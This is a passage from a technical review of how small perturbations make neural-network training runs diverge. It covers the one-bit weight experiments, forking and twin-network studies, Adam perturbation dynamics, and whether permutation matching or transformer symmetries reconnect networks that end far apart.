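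Jiménez-González and colleagues attribute the faster learning to a balance between exploring weight space and improving the current solution. But a higher learning rate makes steps longer, and longer steps could speed up learning and increase sensitivity without one causing the other. Separating the two effects would require changing the sensitivity while keeping the learning rate fixed. Their later paper, *Scalar Representations of Neural Network Training Dynamics* (2026), suggests that runs explore more at higher learning rates. They reduced each set of weights to a single number and compared where 26 runs with almost identical starting weights ended up. The end points stayed close together below a learning rate of about 7.5 and spread widely above it.

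High learning rates may also make overshooting a cause of the growth, in addition to negative curvature, which was nearly the only cause in the networks of Herrmann and colleagues. In the fastest-learning networks, the largest curvature approached 2/η and stayed near it, a condition known as the edge of stability. Farid found something similar in a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Several curvatures were 5% to 14% above 2/η, which corresponds to growth of about 10% to 28% per step along those directions, but training did not fail. The curvature along the direction in which the network moved equalled 2/η.

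### Is the growth really exponential?

Kwok and colleagues got a different result with more realistic training. They took pairs of identical image classifiers, slightly changed the weights of one copy, and trained both on the same batches of CIFAR-10 photographs. Neither the distance between the two networks' weights nor the loss barrier between them grew exponentially.

This is consistent with the growth equation. Kwok and colleagues derive only an upper limit from it, by assuming that the difference always lies along the direction that expands fastest and that every step expands it as much as the worst step does, so actual growth can be much slower. The equation also does not directly predict the barrier, which depends on the loss at all the points between the two networks.

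The most likely way to reconcile the findings is that exponential growth occurs but ends very early. Kwok and colleagues changed the weights by amounts from 0.01% to 10% of their initial size, and the resulting curves were almost indistinguishable. If the growth equation had still applied, a difference that started a thousand times larger would have stayed a thousand times larger. The small differences must therefore have caught up with the large ones before most of the measurements.

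With a factor of 1.2 per step, catching up would take about 38 steps. These networks started with a very low learning rate and raised it over the first 500 steps, which would stretch the 38 steps to about 190 if the curvature stayed the same. The whole run had 25,000 steps, so such a phase would look like a sudden jump at the start of a plot of all of training. Because the learning rate was changing, the growth would not have been a simple exponential even while the equation held.

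*Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) found signs of the same early saturation in a language model with 77 million weights. Partway through training, the researchers changed the weights by relative amounts ranging from one millionth to one ten-thousandth. After 200 more steps on the same data, the size of the change made little difference to how far apart the runs were, even though the largest change was a hundred times the smallest.

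The same-seed language models of Chang and colleagues, with about a billion weights, also separated quickly. The distance between them grew by an average of roughly 9% per step over the first 100 steps. But this figure comes from only two measurements, too few to show whether the growth was exponential, and hardware nondeterminism kept adding new differences throughout.

Early saturation is still an inference. Growth in larger networks may instead be slower than exponential from the start, since each new batch changes the curvature and may make an expanding direction contract. Plotting the distance between runs at each of the first few hundred steps, for starting differences of very different sizes, would help decide between these explanations. If the early growth is exponential, the curves should be parallel on a logarithmic scale before they merge.

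### How Adam changes the calculation

Researchers usually train language models with Adam or a close relative of it. Because Adam's running averages affect its next step, the weights alone do not describe the state of a run. Liu and colleagues therefore track three quantities, (θ, m, v), where *m* is the running average of the gradient and *v* that of its square. If *g* is the gradient on the current batch, one step is

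$$m_{t+1} = \beta_1 m_t + (1-\beta_1)\, g_t$$

$$v_{t+1} = \beta_2 v_t + (1-\beta_2)\, g_t^2$$

$$\theta_{t+1} = (1-\eta w)\,\theta_t - \eta\, \frac{\hat m_{t+1}}{\sqrt{\hat v_{t+1}}+\epsilon}$$

The constants β₁ and β₂ set how long past gradients influence the averages, *w* is a weight decay that slightly shrinks the weights, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The hats mark a correction that matters only early in training, when the averages contain few gradients.

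To find out how a small difference spreads, Liu and colleagues differentiate each line. A weight difference δθ changes the gradient by h = Hδθ, as before. That change then enters both averages:

$$\delta m_{t+1} = \beta_1\, \delta m_t + (1-\beta_1)\, h_t$$

$$\delta v_{t+1} = \beta_2\, \delta v_t + 2(1-\beta_2)\, g_t h_t$$

(The products are taken separately for each weight.) Writing *d* for the denominator √v̂ + ε, the change in the direction of the update is

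$$\delta u_{t+1} = \frac{\delta \hat m_{t+1}}{d} - \frac{\hat m_{t+1}\, \delta \hat v_{t+1}}{2\sqrt{\hat v_{t+1}}\; d^2}$$

and the new weight difference is

$$\delta\theta_{t+1} = (1-\eta w)\,\delta\theta_t - \eta\,\delta u_{t+1}$$

The loop then starts again with the new weight difference. A difference in the averages *m* or *v* can also start it. Suppose that two runs have the same weights but that *m* differs by 10⁻⁶ between them. If the learning rate and the denominator are both 0.001 and β₁ is 0.9, the weights differ by about 9×10⁻⁷ after one step. Differences in *v* can last much longer than differences in *m*, because β₂ is usually closer to 1 than β₁ is.

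Dividing by *d* also changes the curvature above which a difference grows. In a simplified case with one weight, no momentum and a constant *v*, each step multiplies the difference by 1 − ηλ/d, so the difference grows when the curvature λ exceeds 2d/η instead of 2/η. A weight that has recently had small gradients has a small *d*, so even moderate curvature can make differences in it grow.

Liu and colleagues tested whether the averages matter in practice. At ten points during the training of their 77-million-weight model, they changed either the weights, *m* or *v* by one part in 100,000 and continued both versions on the same batches. After 200 steps, they compared the two versions' updates, measuring the gap relative to the size of the original update. The average gap was 0.505 after a change to the weights, 0.507 after a change to *m* and 0.529 after a change to *v*. Disturbing the optimiser's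 memory was therefore about as disruptive as disturbing the model. (Such changes can also alter many of the model's predictions while its loss barely moves.)

When the two versions were given different batches instead, the gap was about 1.43. Two unrelated updates of equal length differ by √2 (about 1.41) times that length, so these updates had almost nothing in common. Changing the data order adds a new and fairly large difference at every step, so the runs separate even without amplification.

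The timing of the change to the weights mattered a great deal. After a change at step 2,000, the updates differed by 0.960, almost their full size. After the same change at step 4,000, they differed by only 0.039. Across the ten points, the final gap had a correlation of 0.98 with the learning rate at the time of the change. This fits the growth equation, in which the learning rate multiplies the curvature. But the learning rate also fell steadily over the second part of training, so with ten points from a single run, its effect is hard to separate from that of the model's progress.

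## How small a disturbance changes the final network, and until when in training?

Changing the last binary digit of a single weight before training starts can produce a final network that differs from the original almost as much as one trained from a new seed. How long this sensitivity lasts depends on the measure used. In image classifiers, two runs that separate after the first few per cent of training often have no loss barrier between them at the end, but they may still disagree on about as many predictions as runs that separated at the first step.

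### One bit in one weight

In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) measured how much each source of randomness contributes to the differences between runs. They trained a 14-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10. For each source with its own seed, they varied that seed over 100 runs and held everything else fixed. GPU rounding has no seed, so they turned off deterministic mode and repeated the same training 100 times. Each run lasted 500 epochs (passes through the training data) and reached about 90% accuracy.

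| What varied between the 100 runs | Standard deviation of accuracy (percentage points) | Average disagreement between two runs |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| Data order | 0.25 | 10.6% |
| Augmentation | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| GPU rounding | 0.22 | 10.5% |
| All four | 0.26 | 10.7% |
| One bit of one initial weight | 0.21 | 10.6% |

The four sources had nearly the same effect, and their effects did not accumulate when all of them varied. The standard deviation of accuracy was then 0.26 points, whereas it would have been about 0.47 if the sources had contributed independently.

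The runs summarized in the last row differed only in one initial weight. Summers and Dinneen picked a weight at random and changed it to the next larger or smaller number that the 32-bit format can store. In one example, −0.0066514308 became −0.0066514313. That network's accuracy differed from the original's by 0.18 points after one epoch, 2.33 after two and 10.42 after three. By the end of training, the two accuracies were nearly equal, at 90.12% and 90.0%.

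Results were similar on other tasks. On ImageNet, with 20 runs of an 18-layer classifier, a one-bit change led to 20.6% disagreement, compared with 20.7% for all sources of randomness together. In a small, older recurrent language model, disagreement on next-word predictions was 17.7% and 17.4%, respectively.

### A floor under every source of randomness

The one-bit result helps explain why different sources of randomness produce similar amounts of variation. Training turns a change in the tenth decimal place of one weight into disagreement on about a tenth of the test images. A different data order, a different crop of a photograph or a rounding error also changes the weights, usually by more than that, and training amplifies those changes. Summers and Dinneen therefore conclude that any source that affects the weights early in training should produce at least about as much variation as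 the one-bit change.

Replacing all the initial weights has no greater effect than changing one bit, probably because disagreement between networks levels off, as the distance between their weights does. A minimum doesn't explain this.

A one-bit change has less effect on some networks. In a linear model, such changes did not alter a single test prediction in 100 runs. Adding one fully connected hidden layer brought the instability back, with 23.4% disagreement after a one-bit change and 24.9% from all sources of randomness. When the hidden layer was convolutional, meaning that it applied the same small filters all over the image, the figures were 6.4% and 12.7%. On handwritten digits, where the networks were more than 99% accurate, they were 0.30% and 0.56%. In those last two cases, a one-bit change produced only about half as much disagreement as all sources did.

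Making the 14-layer network eight times as wide reduced disagreement to 3.8%, both for a one-bit change and for all sources of randomness together. But wider networks also made fewer mistakes, which limits how often two of them can disagree.

In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) found in a replication on CIFAR-10 that the result also depends on how long training lasts. Like Summers and Dinneen, Jordan gave initial weights, data order and augmentation separate seeds, but trained 4,000 networks for each combination. After four epochs, the standard deviation of accuracy was 0.38 points when only the initial weights varied and 0.45 when everything did. After 64 epochs, they were 0.158 and 0.160, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

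Jordan also multiplied one random initial weight by 1.001. In short training, 7.0% to 7.5% of the changed network's predictions differed from the original's, compared with about 8.5% between networks with different seeds. After 128 epochs, the figures were 5.14% for the changed weight and 5.19% for different seeds. Changing only the first batch, or only the numerical precision of the first step, had a similar effect.

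A plausible explanation is that a tiny difference needs time to grow. In Jordan's main experiments an epoch was only 100 steps, so a disturbance may still be growing when a run of a few epochs ends. This is compatible with the original study, in which Summers and Dinneen found that the spread of accuracy changed little between 50 and 2,000 epochs of training, because they did not test runs as short as Jordan's.

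Training length may also help explain why earlier studies disagreed about which source of randomness matters most. Jordan cites some that found a larger effect from initial weights and one that found a larger effect from data order. The sources have different effects when training is short, so their ranking could depend on the training recipe.

### Copying a network partway through training

These experiments mostly disturb a network at the start of training. To find out when the sensitivity ends, Frankle and colleagues trained a network for some number of steps, made two copies, and trained the copies to the end with different data orders and augmentations. They then measured the barrier in classification error between the two finished networks, and repeated the experiment, copying the network at different points in training.

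Copies made at the start of training usually had a high barrier between them, but the barrier fell below the 2% threshold if the copying happened late enough. From that point on, chance no longer affected which linearly connected region the network ended in.

| Network | Task | Share of training after which copies have no barrier |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet (266,000 weights) | Handwritten digits | 0% |
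| VGG-16 (14.7 million weights) | CIFAR-10 | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20 (274,000 weights) | CIFAR-10 | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 20% |

The ImageNet networks took much longer to become stable than the CIFAR-10 ones. The number of weights can't be the only reason, because VGG-16 has more than 50 times as many as ResNet-20 and became stable sooner. The figures in the table come from test images. On the training images, ResNet-50 became stable later than 20% of the way through training, and Inception-v3 was not stable at any point tested.

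Copies made later also have less training left in which to move apart, which might explain the result without any change in sensitivity. Frankle and colleagues tested this on the two CIFAR-10 networks by training every pair of copies for the full length of a normal run and restarting the learning rate schedule. The barriers were indistinguishable from those in the first experiment.

The networks were far from fully trained when they became stable. ResNet-20 still misclassified about 25% of test images then, compared with 8.3% at the end, and its weights were closer to their initial values than to their final ones. The final distance between the copies was more than half the distance a network travels in the whole of training, even though every network on the line between them was about as accurate as they were.

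### One disturbance followed by identical training

In the forking experiment, each new batch disturbs the copies again, so the result depends both on how sensitive the network is and on how much noise follows. Kwok and colleagues separated the two by disturbing the network only once:

1. Train a network up to a chosen step.
2. Make two copies of it.
3. Add a small disturbance of a chosen size to the weights of one copy.
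4. Train both copies to the end with the same batches, the same augmentations and deterministic arithmetic.
5. Measure how different the finished networks are.

When they left out the disturbance, the two copies stayed exactly identical, so any difference at the end must come from step 3.

They expressed the size of a disturbance relative to the size of the network's initial weights. They used two kinds of disturbance, one in the direction of a training step on an extra, randomly chosen batch and the other in a random direction.

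At the start of training, a disturbance of 0.01%, the smallest applied to the whole network, was enough to produce a large barrier between image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. Applying the same relative disturbance to just one weight out of roughly a million still produced a barrier. That disturbance was well below the level of hardware noise, so the experiment required deterministic training.

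The network quickly became more stable. When Kwok and colleagues applied the same disturbances after 125 of the 25,000 training steps (0.5%), the barriers were much smaller. Halfway through training, only the largest disturbance, 10%, still produced a barrier. So by then the network could withstand disturbances hundreds of times larger than those that had changed the outcome at the start.

The networks became more stable during warm-up, the phase when the learning rate is still rising, so large steps alone don't explain the early sensitivity. Most likely, the network changes a great deal during those first steps and reaches a part of weight space where differences grow less.

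The direction of a disturbance made little difference at the start of training, when random disturbances and those that imitated a training step both produced high barriers. Later, networks tolerated the random ones better. A network that seems robust to random noise in its weights may therefore still be sensitive to a change in its data.

The barriers also do not seem to arise just because the two networks have their neurons in a different order, since Kwok and colleagues could not remove the barriers by matching up the neurons.

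### Settings that make training more or less stable

Kwok and colleagues repeated the experiment with different training recipes, all of which reached 88% to 90% accuracy. Extending the warm-up from 2% to 20% of training made the networks more stable. Using a wider network with fewer layers and a similar number of weights improved stability more than any other single change. Combining the two changes helped more than either alone, but a disturbance at the first step still produced a barrier.

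Networks trained with Adam were less stable than those trained with SGD. Kwok and colleagues suggest that Adam leads networks to regions where the loss is more sharply curved, though they did not test this.

The effect of batch size is unclear because the paper contradicts itself. The main text reports that larger batches improve stability, but an appendix reports that they lead to higher barriers. The large-batch runs also had only 10,000 steps instead of 25,000, which complicates the comparison. Earlier forking experiments cited in the paper found that larger batches helped. But in a forking experiment, a larger batch also makes the disturbance itself smaller, because the gradient averages over more examples. This doesn't happen when the experimenter sets the size of the disturbance. The paper is also inconsistent about weight decay.

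A setting that lowers the barrier may not make the final accuracy more predictable. Summers and Dinneen tried different learning rates, amounts of momentum from 0 to 0.999, Adam, and a limit on the size of gradients. None of these reduced the variation between finished networks.

### Longer pretraining can make fine-tuning less stable

Fine-tuning is often stable in image classifiers, as one might expect given that it starts from weights that have already had a lot of training. Kwok and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 and then fine-tuned it on the ten classes of CIFAR-10. Disturbances of up to 1% produced no measurable barrier when fine-tuning started from the end of pretraining. But when it started from a checkpoint only 0.24% of the way through pretraining, it was about as unstable as training from random weights.

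The weights separated even where there was no barrier. After a disturbance of 0.001% near the start of fine-tuning, the weights of the two copies ended 39.4 apart. A disturbance a thousand times larger left them 40.4 apart. Fine-tuning therefore amplified tiny differences until they stopped growing, but both copies stayed in the same low-loss region.

Language models did not follow the same pattern. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, an early language model with about 110 million weights, from checkpoints at 20,000, 200,000 and 2,000,000 steps of pretraining. On two of the five tasks, the checkpoint with the most pretraining had the largest barriers. One of those two tasks was QNLI, in which the model decides whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. They also fine-tuned OLMo-1B, which has about a billion weights, on school-level maths problems from checkpoints at 4 billion,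 1.5 trillion and 3 trillion tokens of pretraining. Later checkpoints again led to larger barriers.

The difference is probably not just between images and text. Among the vision transformers tested (image classifiers built like language models), the one with an extra round of training before fine-tuning had barriers about ten times as high as those of a model of the same size without it. This is fairly weak evidence, because each fine-tuning figure averages only two runs.

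Kwok and colleagues suggest that long pretraining may fit a model too closely to its pretraining data and make it brittle. As evidence, they note that before fine-tuning, the final BERT checkpoint was less accurate on QNLI than the two earlier ones. This is weak evidence, because all three scored between 44% and 54% on a task with two possible answers, which is close to guessing.

The final BERT checkpoint was less stable than the earlier ones but more accurate after fine-tuning on QNLI, reaching 91% compared with 89% and 84%. The larger barriers make two fine-tuned copies harder to merge by averaging their weights, even if each works well by itself.

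### Changing a single training example

A disturbance can also come from the data. Speck and Shepard (2026), in *Learned, Then Lost*, tested how changing a single training example affects a language model. They trained 32 models, each with 124 million weights, on about 2.5 billion tokens of web text, using eight seeds and four versions of the data. Three of the versions differed from the original only in one of the 256 examples in the batch at step 200 of 9,536.

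The replacement contained a 194-token passage. One version was about a real musician whose name appears four times in the training data, another was about an invented person, and the third consisted of random characters. Training was deterministic, and models with the same seed were identical to the last bit until the replacement.

| | Changed example, same seed | Different seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Final weight distance | 235 | 533 |
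| Loss barrier (nats per token) | 0.148 | 4.93 |

One example thus produced 44% of the distance that a new seed produces, but only 3% of the barrier. The 3% may be too low a measure of how different the models are. The barrier between different seeds is so high that it may be near the maximum possible, whereas distance has no comparable limit. Speck and Shepard also detected no effect on the models' loss on new text.

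The passage's content made almost no difference to how far the models moved from their unchanged counterparts. The distances for the three passages were within 2% of each other at every point measured. For the invented-person passage, the distance was 1.4 fifty steps after the replacement, 8.7 after another fifty steps, and 220 by the middle of training, close to its final value of 237.

Early measurements of the loss would have been misleading, because the difference in loss between the changed and unchanged models shrank to about a tenth of its initial size within ten steps, then grew more than a hundredfold by about step 300. After that, it slowly declined.

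After fifty steps, models that had seen one of the two prose passages predicted it better than models that had seen the other, by 0.039 nats per token for the invented person and 0.044 for the musician. By the end of training, Speck and Shepard could no longer detect this advantage. For the invented person, they would probably have detected an effect of the original size, but for the musician the final measurements were too noisy to rule one out. The lasting difference in the weights therefore seems to come mostly from later training amplifying a small early change, rather than from the models remembering the passage.

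The small barrier fits the pattern in image classifiers, since the replacement came 2% of the way into training rather than at the first step. The billion-weight models that Chang and colleagues retrained with the same seed ended much further apart, at 93% of the distance between models trained with different seeds. Hardware noise disturbed those runs from the first step onward, which may explain the gap, but the studies also used different models and data. Speck and Shepard tested only one point in training, so their experiment can't show how the effect depends on when the disturbance happens. Language models may also have sensitive periods in the middle of pretraining.

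### Why randomness that starts late can still matter

Summers and Dinneen concluded from one experiment that the beginning of training is not particularly sensitive, which seems to conflict with the sharp gain in stability that Kwok and colleagues found within the first 0.5% of training. Summers and Dinneen trained copies of a network identically for a number of epochs, then let a source of randomness vary. When the variation began after 50 of the 500 epochs, the final spread in accuracy was nearly as large as when it was there from the start. Starting it later reduced the spread only gradually.

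Summers and Dinneen measured the spread of accuracy when randomness continued to the end of training, while Kwok and colleagues measured the loss barrier after a single disturbance. Other experiments show that the choice of measurement and the type of disturbance each matter.

| Experiment | Disturbance | Measure | Effect of a later start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summers and Dinneen | Continuing | Spread of accuracy | Falls gradually |
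| Frankle and colleagues | Continuing | Barrier | Disappears after 1.5% to 20% of training |
| Frankle and colleagues | Continuing | Disagreement | Barely changes |
| Jordan | Single | Disagreement | Falls |
| Kwok and colleagues | Single | Barrier | Falls sharply within 0.5% of training |

Frankle and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that the choice of measure matters, because they applied two measures to the same pairs of networks. As they made the copies later in training, the barrier disappeared, but the number of test images that the copies classified differently stayed about the same. Two networks can lie far apart in the same low-loss region and make different mistakes. Those differences affect the spread of accuracy but not the barrier. If Summers and Dinneen had measured barriers between their late-starting runs, they might well have found none, because 10% of training comes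 after both CIFAR-10 networks in the forking experiment had become stable.

The type of disturbance matters. Runs that start to see different batches after epoch 50 receive new disturbances for another 450 epochs, while a single late disturbance has to grow by itself in a network that has become more stable. This fits Jordan's finding that a single disturbance causes less disagreement the later it happens. Kwok and colleagues compared the two methods directly and found that a single disturbance, scaled to match the noise of one training step, produced smaller barriers than continuing noise did.

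Disagreement may not stay constant when continuing randomness starts later. *Deep learning versus kernel learning* (2020) reports a forking experiment with the same type of network, also on CIFAR-10, but with a constant learning rate. The barrier disappeared for copies made after two or three epochs. Beyond that point, copies made later agreed more in their predictions. Frankle and colleagues themselves found that disagreement fell in pruned networks, from which they had removed most of the weights. As the barrier between copies of a pruned ResNet-20 disappeared, the number of test images they classified differently fell from about 1,100 to 350 out of 10,000. Better accuracy explains only part of that drop.

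How much of their training two runs need to share therefore depends on the purpose. Sharing the early part may be enough if engineers want to merge two image classifiers by averaging their weights. But if they need both networks to give the same answer to every input, sharing even the first 10% of training leaves most of the variation between runs.

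## Are networks that end far apart the same network with its neurons reordered?

Reordering neurons explains only part of the difference between networks that end far apart. It can bring some independently trained networks close enough for weight averaging to work, but mainly when the networks are very wide, and language models need other adjustments too. When two networks start out identical and then separate, the reordering method researchers have tried does not bring them back together. Even a successful match would not show that the two networks reach their answers in the same way.

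### Two copies of one network, far apart

Consider a network with one input, two hidden neurons and one output:

$$f(x) = a_1\,\mathrm{relu}(w_1 x) + a_2\,\mathrm{relu}(w_2 x)$$

The function relu leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Let the weights (w₁, a₁, w₂, a₂) be (1, 3, 2, 1). For an input of 1, the first neuron contributes 3 and the second contributes 2, so f(1) = 5.

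Swapping the neurons gives the weights (2, 1, 1, 3). The contributions are now 2 and 3, and the output is unchanged for every input. Yet the distance between the two sets of weights is √10, or about 3.2, which is almost as large as the weights themselves (√15, or about 3.9). Averaging the two sets gives (1.5, 2, 1.5, 2), which changes f(1) from 5 to 6. So there can be a loss barrier between two copies of the same network.

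The number of possible orderings grows extremely fast with the number of neurons. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) calculate in *Git Re-Basin* that a network with three hidden layers of 512 neurons has about 10³⁴⁹⁸ orderings. Ordinary training does not favour any particular one. Two runs may learn much the same features, but the random initial weights determine which neuron learns which feature, as Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond Structural Symmetries*.

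Reordering a network's neurons leaves every prediction unchanged, but the image classifiers that Summers and Dinneen trained from different seeds disagreed on about a tenth of their test images, so they can't be exact reorderings of one another. They might still be nearly the same after reordering. In 2021, Entezari and colleagues conjectured that if networks are wide enough, most solutions found by SGD can be reordered so that no barrier remains on the straight line between any two of them. All these solutions would then share one basin, a connected region of low loss, which looks like many basins only because each ordering of the neurons produces another copy.

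### How matching works

Matching algorithms look for the reordering of network B that makes it most similar to network A. Ainsworth and colleagues tested three kinds.

*Activation matching* gives both networks the same inputs and pairs up neurons that respond alike. *Weight matching* needs no data and pairs up neurons with similar incoming and outgoing weights. In the example above, each neuron is a pair (w, a), and the similarity score for two neurons is the sum of the products of their corresponding weights. Pairing the neurons in their listed order gives a total of 5 + 5 = 10, while pairing them crosswise gives 10 + 5 = 15. Weight matching therefore selects the crosswise pairing, which reduces the distance to zero.

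In a deep network, reordering one layer changes the best order for the layers next to it. Ainsworth and colleagues proved that finding the best order for all layers at once is computationally intractable in general, so their algorithm optimises one layer at a time and repeats until nothing improves. The algorithm took 3 seconds on the network with three layers of 512 neurons. In a few tests, they shuffled a network's neurons at random and the algorithm recovered the original order exactly.

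The third kind, *learned matching*, adjusts the reordering by gradient descent to lower the loss of the blended network. It gave the best results but took by far the most computation.

### Wide networks match and narrow ones mostly don't

By reordering neurons, Ainsworth and colleagues removed the barrier between simple networks trained on handwritten digits, and between very wide versions of ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10. The wide ResNet-20s were the first independently trained ResNets to be connected without a barrier. At the standard width, a barrier remained. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, reordering the neurons reduced the barrier by 67%.

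Reordering neurons still works less well for narrow networks. In November 2026, *BUMP* reported that barriers between ResNet-20 networks at one or two times the standard width remained large after weight matching. This doesn't disprove the conjecture, because the conjecture concerns wide networks and no one can check every possible reordering. But many networks in everyday use are not 16 or 32 times wider than standard.

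Matched networks aren't copies of each other, even when they are wide. The same paper reports a small gain in accuracy near either end of the line between them. At 16 times the standard width, a blend of 90% of one network and 10% of its matched partner was on average 0.18 percentage points more accurate than the first network alone. Moving the first network towards random weights instead brought no gain. Blending identical networks would change nothing, so the two have probably learned slightly different things.

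Some evidence suggests that each neuron's role is set early in training. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) reports that a reordering computed from two finished networks also connects their earlier checkpoints, with essentially no loss barrier throughout training. Ainsworth and colleagues, however, could not find a good reordering from the early checkpoints alone.

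Weight matching usually leaves the networks far apart, even where it removes the barrier. This is possible because a layer's inputs tend to vary in only a few directions, and weights that act on other directions have little effect. *Analysis of Linear Mode Connectivity via Permutation-Based Weight Matching* (2024) illustrates this with two layers of nine weights each. The distance between them is 1.24, about three quarters of the size of either one. But for the input (0.974, −0.077, 0.213), both give an output of about (−0.34, 1.12, 0.60). For the input (0, 1, 0), one gives about (0.00, 0.30, −0.79) and the other about (−0.32, −0.16, −0.11). If the data contained only inputs like the first, the two layers would be interchangeable. Bürgin and colleagues call this equivalence data-dependent, because it may fail on inputs that were not in the training data.

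### A low barrier without any matching

A barrier of zero is weaker evidence of a shared solution than it seems. Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025) found in *Do We Really Need Permutations?* that very wide networks can be averaged without first matching their neurons. With ResNet-20 at 32 times the standard width, the average of two unmatched networks was only 2.7 percentage points less accurate than the originals. With weight matching, the average was 5.1 points less accurate. Shuffling the neurons at random also did little harm to accuracy.

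Their explanation is that the blended network runs both originals side by side. Suppose that networks A and B have weights W and activations z at some layer, and that the blended network's activations are half the sum of theirs. The next layer then computes

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(W_A + W_B)\cdot\tfrac{1}{2}(z_A + z_B) = \tfrac{1}{4}\big(W_A z_A + W_B z_B + W_A z_B + W_B z_A\big)$$

The last two terms mix one network's weights with the other's activations. In very wide networks they nearly vanish, because each weight matrix responds to only a small share of the possible directions. This leaves the sum of the two networks' own results, scaled down, so the final output is close to a constant multiple of the average of their outputs. The constant doesn't affect which class scores highest, but it makes the predicted probabilities too even, and the loss barrier disappears only after this is corrected.

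So two very wide networks can have almost no barrier between them even if none of their neurons correspond. When Ito and colleagues weakened the weight decay, which made the matrices respond to more directions, the effect disappeared.

### Language models need more than reordering

A transformer's weights can be changed in more ways without changing its outputs. An attention head, for example, compares tokens by multiplying two lists of numbers, called queries and keys. Doubling all the queries and halving all the keys leaves the result the same. The layers also pass information along a shared list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. After the normalisation layers are rewritten slightly, rotating the whole stream and adjusting every layer that reads from it or writes to it also leaves the output the same. Reordering the numbers in the stream is a special case of this rotation.

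Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) used these freedoms in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*. They removed the barrier between small vision transformers and greatly reduced it between small GPT-2-style language models. Li and Shen (2026) extended the approach in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* by learning adjustments for both networks, where earlier methods changed only one. The first two rows below come from Theus and colleagues and the rest from Li and Shen, who used Pythia, a public family of language models.

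| Networks | Barrier without matching | After weight matching | After learned matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 1.69 | 0.36 | 0.00 |
| Small GPT-2 | 4.35 | 1.57 | 0.41 |
| Pythia, 160 million weights | 6.28 | 6.04 | 0.18 |
| Pythia, 410 million weights | 4.99 | 5.65 | 0.37 |
| Pythia, 1 billion weights | 4.60 | 4.75 | 0.23 |

In both papers, weight matching includes a rotation calculated from the weights alone. It helped the small models a lot but barely helped the Pythia models. When Theus and colleagues restricted learned matching to reordering the residual stream, a barrier of 0.45 remained between the vision transformers and one of 1.58 between the language models. Learned matching improved on weight matching mostly by making fine adjustments to the rotation, and it left the order of neurons and attention heads essentially unchanged.

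Reordering may work better for some small language models. In *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026), reordering reduced the barrier between two models with about 10 million weights each by 61%, or by 75% when the matching could also flip signs. These models had trained for only 1,000 steps. *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025) reports linear connectivity in models that divide their work between several subnetworks, once the subnetworks are matched as well as the neurons.

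Li and Shen call the barrier of 0.18 near zero. If it is in nats, as is usual, the worst blend gives the correct token about 16% less probability on average than the originals do. The barrier stayed low for Pythia at 6.9 billion weights but was much higher for OLMo-7B, a model of similar size, so size alone doesn't determine the barrier. The matching is also learned, and a rotation of 2,048 dimensions has about two million free values, all tuned to lower the loss along the line. The adjustments don't change either network's outputs, so the low-loss path is real, but it is stronger evidence about the shape of the loss surface than about whether the two models work alike.

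### Twins that matching did not reunite

Kwok and colleagues applied weight matching to twins, pairs of ResNet-20 networks that were identical until one of them received a single small disturbance. Matching did not lower the barrier between the twins, although it should have if the disturbance had merely led them to swap the roles of some neurons.

They conclude that the twins probably compute different functions. They argue that weight matching usually lowers the barrier between networks with different initial weights at least a little, even where it can't remove it, but it didn't lower the barrier between the twins.

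The result is good evidence against exact or nearly exact reordering, because weight matching can recover a known shuffle. It also makes sense if the initial weights largely decide which neuron learns which feature. Twins start with the same weights, so they may have had few neurons to reorder.

It is weaker evidence against a shared basin. The networks had roughly a million weights, which corresponds to about twice the standard width of ResNet-20, and at that width even networks from different seeds keep large barriers after matching. Kwok and colleagues also accept that a better method, which would need more computation, might succeed. This happened with Pythia at 410 million weights, where weight matching raised the barrier from 4.99 to 5.65 even though a low-loss line existed. Such a reversal is less likely for ResNets, because relu does not allow free rotations.

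A more decisive test would apply learned matching both to twins and to networks of the same width from different seeds. If it connected the twins, the barrier between them would have been a problem of alignment. If it connected only the networks from different seeds, the case for a real difference between twins would be much stronger. Either way, alignment could not explain why the twins give different answers on some images.

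### What similar activations show

CKA, which compares activations without having to match neurons, has a simple linear form. It uses two tables of one layer's activations, X and Y, with a row for each input and a column for each neuron. After subtracting each column's average, researchers calculate

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}$$

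The double bars stand for the square root of the sum of all squared entries. A score of 1 means the two sets of activations are the same apart from a rotation and an overall change of scale, and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

Kwok and colleagues found that earlier and larger disturbances made the twins' final activations less alike, as measured by CKA, and that less similar twins tended to have higher barriers between them. Because CKA ignores neuron order, reordering can't explain the lower similarity.

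CKA can understate or overstate the difference between two networks. Strongly varying activations dominate the score, so two networks can score close to 1 and still differ in a weak signal that affects their answers. A low score can exaggerate a difference, for example if one network amplifies a signal and its next layer scales it back down. A high score also doesn't guarantee that two networks can be averaged, because CKA ignores the differences in neuron order that make averaging fail.

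Some researchers believe that networks tend towards the same representations. *To Align or Not To Align* (2026) summarises the early evidence: networks trained on the same task learn similar features, and part of one network can often be stitched to part of another. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the boldest version of this view, the Platonic representation hypothesis, which says that capable models of different kinds are converging on a shared representation of the world.

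*To Align or Not To Align* notes that models of images and of text may keep different geometries even after alignment, and that models with different training objectives may differ in which inputs they represent as similar. Stitching is also limited evidence that two networks work the same way, because it shows that one network's later layers can use the information in another's earlier layers, but networks can hold the same information and process it differently.

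### One task, two algorithms

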